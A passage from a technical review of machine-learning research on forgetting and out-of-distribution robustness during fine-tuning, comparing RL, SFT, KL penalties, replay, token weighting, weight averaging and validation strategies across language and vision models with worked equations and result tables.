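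Two further experiments support a causal role for KL divergence. In the first, the researchers worked out which correct labels would keep the network closest to its original outputs, and SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than RL. In the second, SFT on answers from a network already trained with RL matched RL's trade-off. So the answers a model is trained on seem to matter more than the training algorithm. But labels close to the original outputs also differ from arbitrary ones in other ways, such as being less extreme, and these experiments can't fully separate the effects of those differences from the effect of KL.

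In the language models, the same kind of curve had an R² of 0.71. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the weaker fit to noisy estimates of KL and accuracy. They say they don't know by what mechanism a change in outputs on the new task would damage old abilities, or whether the result holds for the largest models.

### Why a model's own samples keep it close

RL differs from SFT mainly in that it trains on the model's own answers and usually also makes the wrong ones less likely. To separate these effects, Shenfeld and colleagues added two methods to the chemistry task. One sampled answers from the current model and trained only on the correct ones, and it behaved like full RL. The other, SimPO, used fixed answers but contrasted correct with incorrect ones, and it behaved like SFT. The benefit therefore came from training on the model's own answers.

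A simple calculation shows why. Suppose a model samples answers from a distribution p, discards the wrong ones and keeps the rest. The surviving answers follow p with the wrong answers removed and the remaining probabilities scaled up to sum to one. Call this q*. For any distribution q that contains only correct answers,

KL(q‖p) = KL(q‖q*) − ln P(correct),

where P(correct) is the probability that the original model answers correctly. The last term doesn't depend on q, so the divergence is smallest when q = q*. Of all the ways to be always right, filtering the model's own answers gives the one closest to the original.

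Take an image of an even digit and a model with four possible answers:

| Distribution | 0 | 4 | 1 | 5 | KL from the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Own correct answers | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0 | 0 | 0.51 |
| Fixed label 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.30 |

Both solutions are always right. But the fixed label forces the model to give up its preferred answer, 4, for one it rarely chose.

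Shenfeld and colleagues extend this to whole training runs and prove that, under certain conditions, RL with a reward of 0 or 1 converges to the always-correct solution with the smallest KL(π‖π₀). The proof treats each step as filtering the model's answers and then fitting the remaining ones almost exactly. It also assumes a family of distributions with a convenient geometry that neural networks don't generally have.

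Ordinary small gradient steps don't reach q* exactly, even in the four-answer example. They strengthen the answer 4 more than the answer 0, because 4 comes up more often. The result is still close, since the divergence would be only 0.69 even if all the probability ended up on 4.

### Answers that are only roughly the model's own

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) reached the same conclusion about the importance of a model's own samples. They trained Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion weights on instruction following, general knowledge (MMLU) and Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. After training on MMLU, for example, Llama 3.1 8B lost an average of 38.5 points on other tasks with SFT and none with RL.

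RL often includes a KL penalty that pulls the model towards its original outputs. Chen and colleagues removed it and found about the same amount of forgetting, except in Llama models trained to follow instructions. Models trained with a simpler RL algorithm learned less but forgot about as little. The KL penalty is therefore usually not what limits forgetting in these models.

They also tested self-SFT, a substitute that needs less compute. It samples answers from the original model once, keeps the correct ones and trains on them. Self-SFT caused a lot of forgetting. Llama 3.2 1B lost 34.6 points on other tasks after self-SFT on MMLU. By the argument above, the model should have stayed very close to the original, because these answers follow the distribution q*.

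A likely reason is that training can continue past a nearby target. Chen and colleagues used five samples per question and two passes through the data, and a model can overfit such a small sample. Lowering the learning rate reduced forgetting, but the models also learned less. Generating new answers before each pass left little or no forgetting, and accuracy on the new task matched or beat that of SFT on another model's answers.

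In *TMS*, Khan, Liu and colleagues (2026) train a model without checking answers. They fine-tune it in the ordinary way, save ten checkpoints and collect answers from each. They then train a fresh copy of the original model on a mixture of these answers and the original examples, with a quarter of the weight on the examples. Qwen 2.5 1.5B, trained on mathematics with this method, scored 62.8% on the new task, compared with 62.4% after SFT and 63.5% after RL. In their main comparison, its score on a science test was 66.9% before training, 42.3% after SFT, 65.4% with the checkpoint mixture and 66.7% after RL.

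Their log of an SFT run also shows that loss on the new task is a poor guide to forgetting. Loss on held-out mathematics problems was lowest after 1,000 steps, so a careful practitioner would probably have stopped there. By then the science score had dropped from 66.9% to 52.3%.

### Weaker correlations with KL

Chen and colleagues also measured KL(π₀‖π) for their smaller models. Each cell below gives the KL divergence on the new task, followed by the average number of points lost on other tasks.

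| Model and new task | Self-SFT | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, instructions | 52.4 / 6.9 | 61.1 / 26.2 | 2.6 / 1.6 |
| Llama 1B, MMLU | 39.3 / 34.6 | 48.4 / 28.9 | 4.1 / 0.3 |
| Llama 1B, Countdown | 796.7 / 25.3 | 1254.7 / 24.2 | 70.6 / −0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, instructions | 25.0 / 3.0 | 47.8 / 6.2 | 1.5 / 0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, MMLU | 3.0 / 14.0 | 9.2 / 11.9 | 0.4 / 0.5 |
| Qwen 1.5B, Countdown | 896.1 / 19.5 | 846.6 / 29.5 | 34.9 / 0.9 |

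The correlation between KL and forgetting across all 18 results was 0.52, which gives an R² of 0.27. *RL's Razor* reported an R² of 0.71, but it fitted a quadratic curve, which is more flexible than a straight line. RL has the lowest KL and the least forgetting in every row. But in four of the six comparisons between self-SFT and SFT, the method with the larger KL caused less forgetting.

The correlation of 0.52 is partly a result of pooling very different tasks. KL is in the hundreds for most of the Countdown runs and below 10 for several of the MMLU ones, perhaps because Countdown answers are longer and divergence adds up over the words of an answer. RL on Countdown had a KL of 70.6 and no forgetting, while self-SFT on MMLU had a KL of 3.0 and lost 14 points. Using the logarithm of KL reduces the effect of these extremes but raises the correlation only to about 0.62. The same KL therefore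 doesn't correspond to the same amount of forgetting across tasks.

In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026) taught two models new facts from invented news stories and biomedical texts, and compared several fine-tuning methods. KL on the training documents was sometimes negatively correlated with forgetting. The table shows the correlations for two kinds of test.

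| Model and documents | Instruction following | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, news | +0.22 | +0.54 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, biomedical | −0.54 | +0.39 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, news | +0.51 | +0.50 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, biomedical | −0.55 | −0.40 |

Each correlation is based on only six runs, so it would have to exceed 0.81 in absolute value to be significant at the 5% level, and none comes close. The results are compatible with a true correlation that is positive, zero or negative. They neither refute Shenfeld and colleagues nor support a general law.

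RL's advantage may also have limits. Chen and colleagues simulated a model's output distribution with two peaks, one for old knowledge and one for the new task. An objective that mimics RL moved the second peak to its target and left the first nearly intact, while one that mimics SFT also took probability from the first. When the target was farther away, the RL version began to forget too. With only one peak, the RL version forgot slightly more than the SFT version.

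### What a small KL guarantees

Khan and colleagues prove a bound that seems to explain why KL predicts forgetting. Let f_x(y) be the score, between 0 and 1, of answer y to prompt x. Then the change in a model's average score on a held-out task is at most

E_x[ √(2 · KL(π(·|x) ‖ π₀(·|x))) ],

where the average runs over that task's prompts. The proof has two steps. A score between 0 and 1 can't change by more than the total variation between the two models' outputs, and Pinsker's inequality says that total variation is at most √(KL/2). (Following these steps exactly gives a limit half as large as the one in the paper.)

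If the KL divergence is 0.02 on every prompt, the score can change by at most 20 percentage points. At 0.5 or above, the bound allows a change of 100 points, so it guarantees nothing. Most of the divergences that Chen and colleagues measured are far above 0.5.

A more basic limitation is that the bound requires KL to be measured on prompts from the held-out task. Suppose fine-tuning on arithmetic leaves a model's answers to arithmetic questions unchanged but makes it answer "7" to every history question. KL on arithmetic is zero, yet the model can no longer answer history questions properly. The bound doesn't rule this out, because KL on the history questions is large. *RL's Razor* measures KL on the new task, so the bound can't explain its result without some link between the two sets of prompts.

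Such a link often seems to exist. Khan and colleagues also found that forgetting rose with KL measured on new-task prompts. A standard approximation shows both why there might be one and why it could fail. For small changes in the weights,

KL(π‖π₀) ≈ ½ (θ − θ₀)ᵀ F (θ − θ₀),

where F is the Fisher information, which measures how strongly each direction of movement affects the model's outputs. Riemer, Miehling and colleagues (2025), in *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning*, use this formula to interpret a KL penalty as a belief that the weights lie near θ₀. Unlike plain squared distance, it counts only movement that changes what the model does. But F is an average over a particular set of prompts. If arithmetic and history depend on similar directions, a small KL on one suggests a small KL on the other. If they don't, it suggests very little.

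### KL penalties and replay

Riemer and colleagues tested a KL penalty directly in supervised fine-tuning. They used LoRA to train Qwen 2.5 models of 1.5 to 14 billion weights on five small writing tasks, such as simplifying text and writing headlines, with 1,000 examples each. LoRA alone caused severe forgetting, although it trained less than 0.5% as many weights as the models contain. The average score on six general benchmarks fell by 9.3 points for the smallest model and by 20.9 for the largest, which ended slightly below the smallest model's original score. In CLIP, by contrast, larger models forgot less.

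The penalty is β times the KL divergence between the fine-tuned and original outputs on the training prompts. The researchers combined it with replay, mixing in passages from a public collection of web text because the original training data were private. Each cell gives the points lost on general benchmarks, followed by the points gained on the new task, averaged over the four model sizes.

| Web passages per training example | β = 0 | β = 0.001 | β = 0.01 | β = 0.1 |
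|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.4 / 2.5 | 8.4 / 2.7 | 1.2 / 1.8 | 0.0 / 0.7 |
| 1 | 5.4 / 2.4 | 2.8 / 2.6 | −0.1 / 1.5 | −0.2 / 0.4 |
| 7 | 4.9 / 2.5 | 2.0 / 2.7 | 0.1 / 1.6 | 0.2 / 0.4 |

A strong penalty (β = 0.1) prevented forgetting, but the model made less than a third of the usual gain on the new task. At β = 0.01, it made about three quarters of the usual gain and forgot very little. The weakest penalty halved forgetting without reducing the gain on the new task. Adding one web passage per example reduced forgetting from 15.4 points to 2.8. Adding more passages reduced it only slightly further and increased training compute in proportion.

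The experiment didn't measure OOD accuracy, which replay had failed to improve in Andreassen and colleagues' image classifiers.

Padmanabhan and colleagues got much less from a penalty of β = 0.1. These are their results for Qwen 2.5 7B after learning from the invented news stories:

| Method | New facts | Instructions | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 15.5 | 80.7 | 49.9 | 78.7 |
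| Fine-tuning | 40.9 | 65.8 | 24.5 | 69.5 |
| Fine-tuning with KL penalty | 40.1 | 69.8 | 27.6 | 75.0 |
| LoRA | 35.6 | 75.9 | 43.5 | 78.7 |
| Fine-tuning, learning rate chosen to limit forgetting | 36.3 | 76.7 | 45.2 | 81.7 |
| DiSC, learning rate chosen to limit forgetting | 44.2 | 77.7 | 44.3 | 76.2 |

The penalty hardly reduced the loss in mathematics. With Llama 3.1 8B, it made instruction following slightly worse than plain fine-tuning did, possibly because the penalty acts only on the text of the news stories, which look nothing like mathematics problems or instructions. The same β also had very different effects in the two studies, so a value that works in one setting may not work in another.

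LoRA preserved much more than full fine-tuning but learned fewer of the new facts. Choosing a better learning rate for full fine-tuning gave almost the same trade-off, so LoRA's advantage here may come mostly from moving the model less at a given learning rate. In Qwen 2.5 3B, however, LoRA learned the news stories as well as full fine-tuning and still forgot less.

Padmanabhan and colleagues' own method, DiSC, uses the frozen original model as a teacher, which predicts the next sentence of a document given the beginning. The student is given only that sentence and trained to match the teacher's predictions, so it has to store the information from the beginning. Because the teacher is the original model with more context, the student learns new facts from outputs that are typical of the original. Models trained with DiSC learned the most facts and forgot about as little as the carefully tuned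 baseline.

Fine-tuning most harmed the skills that the models had learned last. Developers had first trained these models on general text, then trained them to follow instructions, solve problems and write code. Across tasks, the gain from that second stage correlated with the later loss from fine-tuning (0.83 to 0.98 in three models, 0.56 in the fourth). For a chat model, θ₀ thus includes recent and apparently fragile changes that fine-tuning on raw text seems to undo.

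### Giving less weight to unlikely words

A different way to stay close is to learn less from the parts of an example that the original model finds unlikely. Wang, Salzmann and colleagues (2026), in *PriFT*, do this for each token (a word or part of a word). The loss is

−Σ_t m_t · ln π_θ(y_t | x, y_<t),

where y_t is the correct token at position t, x is the prompt and y_<t is the answer so far. Ordinary SFT sets every weight m_t to 1. PriFT-prob sets it to the probability that the frozen original model gives the correct token.

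PriFT-mass uses a cut-off instead. It adds up the original model's probabilities for the correct token and every token no more likely than it, and keeps the correct token if the total is at least one half. For example, suppose the original model gives four candidates the probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. If the second is correct, the total is 0.6, so PriFT-mass keeps it at full weight, while PriFT-prob gives it a weight of 0.3. If the third is correct, the total is 0.3, so PriFT-mass ignores it.

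DFT, an earlier method, uses the model being trained to set the weight of each token. This creates a feedback loop, because tokens that the model already prefers get more weight and become still more likely. Anchored supervised fine-tuning (ASFT) extends DFT with a penalty on KL divergence from the original model.

Wang and colleagues trained two Qwen models on 100,000 mathematics problems with worked solutions and tested them on five other sets of mathematics problems. These tests are closer to measuring OOD accuracy than forgetting, though the shift is probably mild. The researchers sampled 16 answers per problem. The first number is the average share of correct answers, and the second is the share of problems with at least one correct answer.

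| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 21.0 / 64.1 | 29.9 / 66.4 |
| SFT | 23.5 / 55.5 | 23.2 / 55.0 |
| DFT | 35.9 / 53.9 | 36.4 / 57.4 |
| ASFT | 35.9 / 60.9 | 35.0 / 62.3 |
| PriFT-prob | 39.7 / 68.6 | 36.7 / 63.8 |
| PriFT-mass | 40.7 / 69.6 | 39.2 / 65.6 |

ASFT and DFT differ mainly in the KL penalty, so comparing them tests output anchoring fairly directly. The penalty raised the share of problems with at least one correct answer by 5 to 7 percentage points. It left average accuracy unchanged in one model and lowered it by 1.4 points in the other. In this comparison, anchoring mostly preserved variety in the answers. Wang and colleagues ran ASFT themselves as a competing method, so better tuning might improve its scores.

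Without a KL penalty, PriFT did better than ASFT in both models. In code generation with Qwen3-4B-Instruct, SFT lowered the average score on four benchmarks from 51.8% to 43.9% and ASFT lowered it to 47.6%, while PriFT-prob raised it to 55.3%. But every method lowered the model's score on HumanEval+, a programming test, from its initial 82.9%. PriFT-mass lowered it the least, to 78.7%.

Closeness to the original model's outputs doesn't fully explain PriFT's advantage. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B on medical questions, PriFT's KL divergence from the original model was much lower than DFT's but about the same as ordinary SFT's. PriFT-prob still averaged 35.8% on three medical tests, compared with 33.4% for SFT, so what the model learned from seems to have mattered more than how far its outputs moved.

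The method has an obvious drawback when the task requires something new. If the original model gives the name of an unfamiliar drug a probability of 0.01, PriFT-prob gives that token a hundredth of the weight it would have in SFT, and PriFT-mass may give it no weight. Such names could be what the model needs to learn. Wang and colleagues designed PriFT-mass partly to reduce this problem, but they list tasks for which the original model has little relevant knowledge as an open problem.

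## When staying close helps and how close to stay

Anchoring preserves what the pre-trained model does, including its mistakes, so it should help most when that model already does well on the shifted data. In *AutoFT*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2024) provide a fairly direct test by fine-tuning the same CLIP ViT-B/16 on ImageNet, where zero-shot CLIP is strong under shift, and on two WILDS datasets, iWildCam and FMoW, where it is weak. The OOD scores are average accuracy on the five ImageNet shifts, macro F1 on iWildCam and worst-region accuracy on FMoW.

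| Method (OOD score) | ImageNet | iWildCam | FMoW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 58.7 | 11.0 | 18.7 |
| Fine-tuning | 54.8 | 35.0 | 39.2 |
| L2-SP | 57.9 | 35.3 | 39.4 |
| LP-FT | 60.5 | 34.7 | 40.4 |

L2-SP gained 3.1 points over ordinary fine-tuning on ImageNet but no more than 0.3 on the other two. Averaging the fine-tuned and original weights gained 6.5 points on ImageNet and none on iWildCam. The iWildCam result may be due mostly to how Choi and colleagues chose the mixing weight α, which they did by ID validation. Since neither the ID nor the OOD score changed, the chosen mixture was probably almost all fine-tuned weights. Wortsman and colleagues gained 6 points on iWildCam with an equal mixture and a larger CLIP model, so a weak starting model doesn't rule out a benefit.

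Anchoring to a weak model can also prevent learning. In *StarFT*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025) compared CaRot, which has a moving teacher, with FLYP, which has none. CaRot did slightly better on ImageNet but much worse in distribution on iWildCam (40.6 against 48.5) and FMoW (51.9 against 68.6). They attribute the gap to the moving teacher, though a frozen one would presumably be at least as harmful here.

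Their own method, StarFT, keeps the frozen zero-shot model as its teacher. It adds irrelevant phrases such as "in the mountains" to the captions and matches the student's outputs to the teacher's only on captions of the *wrong* classes, so the teacher's low confidence in the right class doesn't limit the student's. StarFT scored 50.1 on iWildCam and 68.4 on FMoW, similar to or better than FLYP, and averaged 64.4% over four ImageNet shifts, compared with 60.6% for FLYP.

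### ImageNet-RIB

Most studies of CLIP fine-tune it on ImageNet and test it on ImageNet's variants. *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification* introduced ImageNet-RIB, a benchmark that uses the variants for fine-tuning as well as testing. It includes eight datasets: the usual five, two sets of photographs that software converted into cartoons and drawings, and ImageNet-C, which adds noise, blur and other corruptions. The researchers fine-tune a model on one of the eight, record the average change in accuracy on the other seven, and repeat this for each dataset. The final score is the mean of the eight averages.

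The main experiments used ViT-B/16 models that had already been fine-tuned on ImageNet. They differed in their first pre-training dataset: ImageNet-1K (the usual ImageNet), the larger ImageNet-21k, OpenAI's 400 million captioned images, or LAION-2B's two billion. The two models in this table pre-trained on ImageNet-1K and ImageNet-21k also had strong data augmentation and regularisation during pre-training.

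| Method (mean change in points) | ImageNet-1K | ImageNet-21k | OpenAI | LAION-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | +1.3 | −5.5 | −38.0 | −38.1 |
| Linear probing | +0.7 | −0.3 | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| LoRA | +0.9 | −2.1 | −3.6 | −3.6 |
| Weight penalty (EWC) | +2.8 | +0.6 | −12.7 | −12.5 |
| Distillation (LwF) | +3.1 | −1.0 | −33.1 | −33.9 |
| LP-FT | +2.3 | −2.6 | −36.9 | −37.1 |
| Weight averaging, equal mixture | +3.6 | +1.7 | −18.1 | −21.6 |
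| Average of four models | +3.9 | +2.2 | −16.0 | −17.9 |

EWC is L2-SP with larger penalties for weights that seem important to the old task, and LwF is distillation from the original model. The last row is for an average of the original model and the models produced by ordinary fine-tuning, EWC and LwF.

The LAION-2B model started ahead of the ImageNet-1K model but ended far behind it after fine-tuning. Its average on the eight datasets fell from 61.5% to 23.4%, while the ImageNet-1K model's average rose from 42.7% to 44.0%.

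Regularisation and averaging increased a small gain for the ImageNet-1K model, although that model was not especially robust to begin with. They only limited the damage to the two web-trained models, and no method improved on the originals. Linear probing and LoRA lost the least, partly because they learned little. After fine-tuning on ImageNet-A, for example, the ImageNet-1K model classified 18.7% of the training images correctly with LoRA, against 97.5% with full fine-tuning.

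LoRA was not reliably safe either. When the researchers skipped the first round of ImageNet training and started from the LAION-2B model's caption head, LoRA lost 52.5 points, compared with 37.4 for full fine-tuning.

### How much of the collapse comes from the recipe

The main runs used SGD with a learning rate of 0.001, whereas most work on fine-tuning CLIP uses AdamW with a rate around 0.00001. With the AdamW recipe, the LAION-2B model lost only 4.8 points instead of 38.1 and reached 99.7% on the fine-tuning data. The researchers stress that the two web-trained models still lost more than the ImageNet models. But subtracting 4.8 from the LAION-2B model's 61.5% average leaves about 57%, compared with about 44% for the ImageNet-1K model. So a smaller pre-training dataset seems to be the better starting point only when the fine-tuning recipe is harsh.

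The amount of fine-tuning data also matters. In the SGD runs, the LAION-2B model lost 32.5 points on ImageNet-R after further training on ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs. A change of style can't explain the loss, because the model had already trained on more than a million photographs of the same kind. When the researchers fine-tuned a LAION-2B model on subsets of ImageNet's training set, smaller subsets did more damage.

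Pre-training on more data seems to make a model more fragile under this recipe. Among ViT-B/32 CLIP models, the mean loss was 7.3 points after pre-training on 100 million LAION images, 23.8 after 400 million and 33.0 after two billion. The researchers don't know why. The features of one middle layer changed especially strongly, but freezing that layer increased the LAION-2B model's loss from 38.1 points to 50.1.

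### Distance between datasets

The researchers measured how much each fine-tuning dataset differs from ImageNet, using a version of the Wasserstein distance that compares labels as well as features. After ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy on ImageNet was lower when the fine-tuning dataset was further away, with correlations between −0.64 and −0.77 for four pre-trained models. But these correlations apparently rest on only five datasets, because the researchers left out those made from ImageNet's validation images. If so, none of the correlations is significant at the 5% level, which would require an absolute value above 0.88.

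Dataset distance had no consistent relationship with accuracy on the other variants, so at best it predicts forgetting of ImageNet, not OOD accuracy. It also doesn't account for the fine-tuning recipe, which changed the LAION-2B model's loss by more than 30 points on the same datasets.

### When frozen features do worst

Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, found the opposite of what the feature-distortion theory predicts. They fine-tuned a vision transformer on each of DomainNet's six styles in turn, using seven methods, and tested it on the other styles. Full fine-tuning had the best OOD accuracy, 73% on average, and linear probing the worst, 61%. In Kumar and colleagues' DomainNet experiment, linear probing beat full fine-tuning by 24 points.

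| | Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues | Kumar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained model | ViT-Base, ImageNet-21k | ResNet-50, CLIP |
| Fine-tuning data | Each of six styles (586,575 images in all) | Sketches (about 20,000 images) |
| Reported OOD accuracy | Highest value during training | Value at the best ID accuracy |
| Full fine-tuning | 73% | 55.5% |
| Linear probing | 61% | 79.7% |

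The pre-trained features are probably the main difference. ImageNet-21k consists mostly of photographs, so features learned from it may describe sketches and clip art poorly, while CLIP's pre-training data included many such images. Freezing poor features preserves their faults, as the MoCo-v1 experiment showed. The model also started with a new head, so it had no robust zero-shot classifier to lose.

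The amount of training data may be part of the explanation. *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning* (2022) found that full fine-tuning usually did better than linear probing with all the training data, but that linear probing could do better with few examples, especially OOD. The amount of data can't be the whole explanation, because Kumar and colleagues also found an OOD advantage for linear probing after training on all of ImageNet.

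Reporting the highest OOD accuracy during training amounts to early stopping with OOD labels, which favours methods whose OOD accuracy later falls. The effect is probably small. When Kumar and colleagues chose their settings by OOD accuracy, fine-tuning improved by 2 points and linear probing by 1. The linear probe may also have trained too slowly, since its chosen learning rate was the highest available for five of the six styles. However, full fine-tuning also used the highest available rate for all six.

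The absolute numbers are hard to reconcile with other work. Averaged over the seven methods, models fine-tuned on Quickdraw reached 72% OOD, compared with 64% for those fine-tuned on photographs. But in Tian, Huang and Kira's experiments, CLIP models fine-tuned on Quickdraw did very badly. This gap suggests that the two studies measured different things, so the ranking of methods is more informative than the absolute numbers.

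LoRA, adapters and training only the bias terms (the constants that each layer adds) all came close to full fine-tuning in this study, although they leave nearly all the original weights frozen. The result therefore counts against freezing *every* feature, but not against staying close to the pre-trained weights. Kutlusan and Li (2026), in *Medical Image Segmentation*, found something similar when they adapted DINOv2 to outline lesions in medical images. For colonoscopy and breast ultrasound, training the bias terms, the first step away from a frozen network, gave most of the available benefit. How much of the network needed training depended on the kind of image, not on the method.

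### Useful features behind useless outputs

A model can have very poor zero-shot accuracy and still have features worth preserving. In *How Does Distribution Shift Shape Pretraining Gains in Neural PDE Surrogates?*, Pochinapeddi, Kanchi and colleagues (2026) trained a network to imitate slow simulations of airflow around a wing. They pre-trained it on 254,909 simulations of one family of wing shapes, then fine-tuned it on 1,000 of another. Before fine-tuning, its error in predicting lift on the new family was 88% of the average lift, barely better than always predicting zero.

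The next table shows the lift error on unseen shapes from the new family. For the second column, the new simulations also modeled where smooth flow turns turbulent, which the pre-training simulations did not.

| What the researchers trained | New shapes | New shapes and new physics |
|---|---|---|
| Whole network from scratch | 0.0537 | 0.0605 |
| Normalisation layers and head | 0.0566 | 0.0602 |
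| Adapter beside the frozen network | 0.0412 | 0.0487 |
| Whole pre-trained network | 0.0387 | 0.0478 |

Updating only the normalisation layers and the head, 0.05% of the weights, was no better than discarding the pre-trained weights. Apparently, rescaling the existing features could not produce the correct outputs. But an adapter that added 5% more weights to the frozen network recovered 83% of full fine-tuning's advantage over training from scratch on the new shapes. The same adapter on a frozen random network had an error of 0.1117, so the adapter was using what the network had learned in pre-training.

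Penalizing changes to the outputs would have been a poor choice here because the original outputs were nearly useless, but keeping the features worked well. So zero-shot accuracy is a better guide to whether to anchor the outputs than to whether to anchor the features. These tests used new shapes from the fine-tuning family, so they measure adaptation, not robustness to a further shift. Each figure also comes from one sample of fine-tuning data.

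The pre-trained weights helped less as data increased. With 1,000 simulations of the new shapes, the pre-trained network was as accurate as one trained from scratch on about 3,300. With all 36,412, the two networks performed almost equally (0.0262 and 0.0266).

### Why ID validation favours weak anchors

Someone fine-tuning a model usually has no labelled OOD data for choosing how strongly to keep the weights close to their pre-trained values. The learning-rate experiments with CLIP showed that a model can do well on ID validation data even when fine-tuning has made it worse on other distributions.

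A model with one weight shows the problem. Let the pre-trained value be 0, the best value for the fine-tuning distribution 1, and the best value for the shifted data m. Fine-tuning on n examples ends at 1 plus random noise with variance σ²/n, and the anchor keeps a share α of that movement. With squared error, the expected losses are

ID: (1 − α)² + α²σ²/n, which is lowest at α = 1 / (1 + σ²/n), and

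OOD: (m − α)² + α²σ²/n, which is lowest at α = m / (1 + σ²/n).

If σ²/n = 0.25 and m = 0.4, ID validation gives α = 0.8, but the best value for the shifted data is 0.32. With unlimited fine-tuning data, these values become 1 and 0.4, so ID validation would remove the anchor entirely. The closer m is to 0, the better the pre-trained model already is on the shifted data and the larger the mistake from using ID validation. The two values agree if m = 1, and if m is greater than 1, ID validation makes the anchor too strong.

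Real cases show the same bias. In ImageNet-RIB, the researchers also held out a fifth of each fine-tuning dataset and kept the epoch with the best validation accuracy. The LAION-2B model's mean loss was then 40.4 points, slightly worse than the 38.1 without validation. Kim and colleagues could add only phrases about backgrounds to their captions, or add phrases about textures and image quality as well. The full set gave higher OOD accuracy (64.8% against 64.4%) but lower ID accuracy (82.4% against 82.9%), and they chose only the background phrases because of their ID validation accuracy. The OOD difference is tiny but in the expected direction.

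In *Winning the Leaderboard, Losing the Distribution*, the researchers chose the speech recogniser's fine-tuned weights over any average based on their main test, which used recordings from the same sources as the training data. That test could show that averaging hurt on speech from those sources, but it could not show whether averaging would have helped on speech from other sources.

### What default settings achieve

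A fixed setting avoids this bias but can't adapt to the task. In ImageNet-RIB, the usual equal mixture (α = 0.5) came within about a point of the best mixture for all five ImageNet-trained ViT-B/16 models. For the LAION-2B model, however, it lost 21.6 points, while the best mixture, which put only a tenth of the weight on the fine-tuned model, lost 2.4. The researchers chose the best mixtures using the test results, so these show the best possible result, which a practitioner might not have reached. The large gap also comes from the harsh SGD recipe, since a milder one leaves less damage for averaging to undo.

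Averaging the fine-tuned weights with the original ones adds little when training has already kept the model close to the original. *Difference Vector Equalization for Robust Fine-tuning of Vision-Language Models* constrains how the features change during fine-tuning. Averaging after this training, with α chosen by ID validation, raised average OOD accuracy only from 63.2% to 63.5%.

Sometimes an anchor doesn't work at any strength. *Infusing fine-grained visual knowledge to Vision-Language Models* (2025) fine-tuned a model on product photographs and tested it on food photographs. A penalty on weight changes preserved performance on food only when it was so strong that the model hardly learned the products. This result concerns forgetting and comes from only one pair of datasets, but it suggests that the type of anchor can matter more than its strength.

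### Tuning on a small shifted set

AutoFT, the method of Choi and colleagues, uses a small labelled set from a *different* shift than the one in the final test. For iWildCam, for example, the validation photographs come from other camera locations than the test photographs. The method searches over the weights of nine loss terms, two of which penalise distance from the pre-trained weights, and over the learning rate, weight decay and random seed. It repeats three steps:

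1. Choose a combination of settings, based on how well earlier combinations did.
2. Fine-tune the original model with it for a few steps (10 for iWildCam, 100 for ImageNet).
3. Score the result on the shifted validation set.

After up to 500 such trials, it fine-tunes the model in full with the best combination. On most of the benchmarks, the search adds at most 5% to the compute of an ordinary run.

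On iWildCam, the researchers ran the same search with an ID and an OOD validation set:

| Method | ID score | OOD score |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 48.1 | 35.0 |
| AutoFT, ID validation | 52.3 | 35.8 |
| AutoFT, OOD validation | 51.0 | 38.3 |
| AutoFT, settings found on FMoW | 49.9 | 35.5 |

Changing only the validation set raised the OOD score by 2.5 points and lowered the ID score by 1.3 points. Settings found on FMoW were hardly better than ordinary fine-tuning, so the best combination seems to depend on the task. The validation set can be small. The OOD score was 37.2 with 200 examples and 38.3 with 1,000, and larger sets did not improve it further.

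A shifted validation set does not always help. On CIFAR-10, whose shifted test sets are very similar to the original, validating on 100 ID examples gave 95.1% OOD accuracy, while validating on four shifted sets gave between 94.5% and 95.5%. These experiments also do not show how much of the gain comes from the anchor, because AutoFT tunes the rest of the loss at the same time. A search over the penalty strength alone, with both kinds of validation set, would show this.

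### Tuning with retrieved images

Researchers who have no labelled shifted set can try to build one. Wang, Liu and Kong (2025), in *Enabling Validation for Robust Few-Shot Recognition*, fine-tuned CLIP on 16 ImageNet photographs per class and retrieved validation images from LAION-400M. The retrieved images are noisy; a search for "lemon", for instance, also finds a yellow umbrella.

Using these images directly fails in the opposite way to ID validation. Fine-tuning steadily lowered accuracy on them, so the best checkpoint by that measure was the untouched model, while accuracy on the training images favoured the last one. The researchers therefore combine the two. For each checkpoint, let a be its training accuracy minus the lowest training accuracy of any checkpoint, and b the same for the retrieved images. They choose the checkpoint with the highest

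gF1 = 2ab / (a + b).

Suppose three checkpoints have training accuracies of 70%, 85% and 95%, and accuracies of 80%, 77% and 65% on the retrieved images. Then (a, b) is (0, 15), (15, 12) and (25, 0), and the scores are 0, 13.3 and 0, so the rule chooses the middle checkpoint. A checkpoint that is worst on either measure always scores zero, so the rule builds in the assumption that some compromise is best. It would still select a checkpoint with a fair amount of fine-tuning for a model like the LAION-2B one under SGD, where almost any fine-tuning did harm.

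The assumption held on ImageNet. Wang, Liu and Kong used the score to decide how many of CLIP's top layers to train, and settled on four. This gave 73.4% accuracy on ImageNet and an average of 61.8% over four distribution shifts. Training every layer gave 72.3% and 59.3%, and linear probing gave 71.5% and 60.7%. No other number of layers did better under shift, although two, three and five came within 0.1 points.
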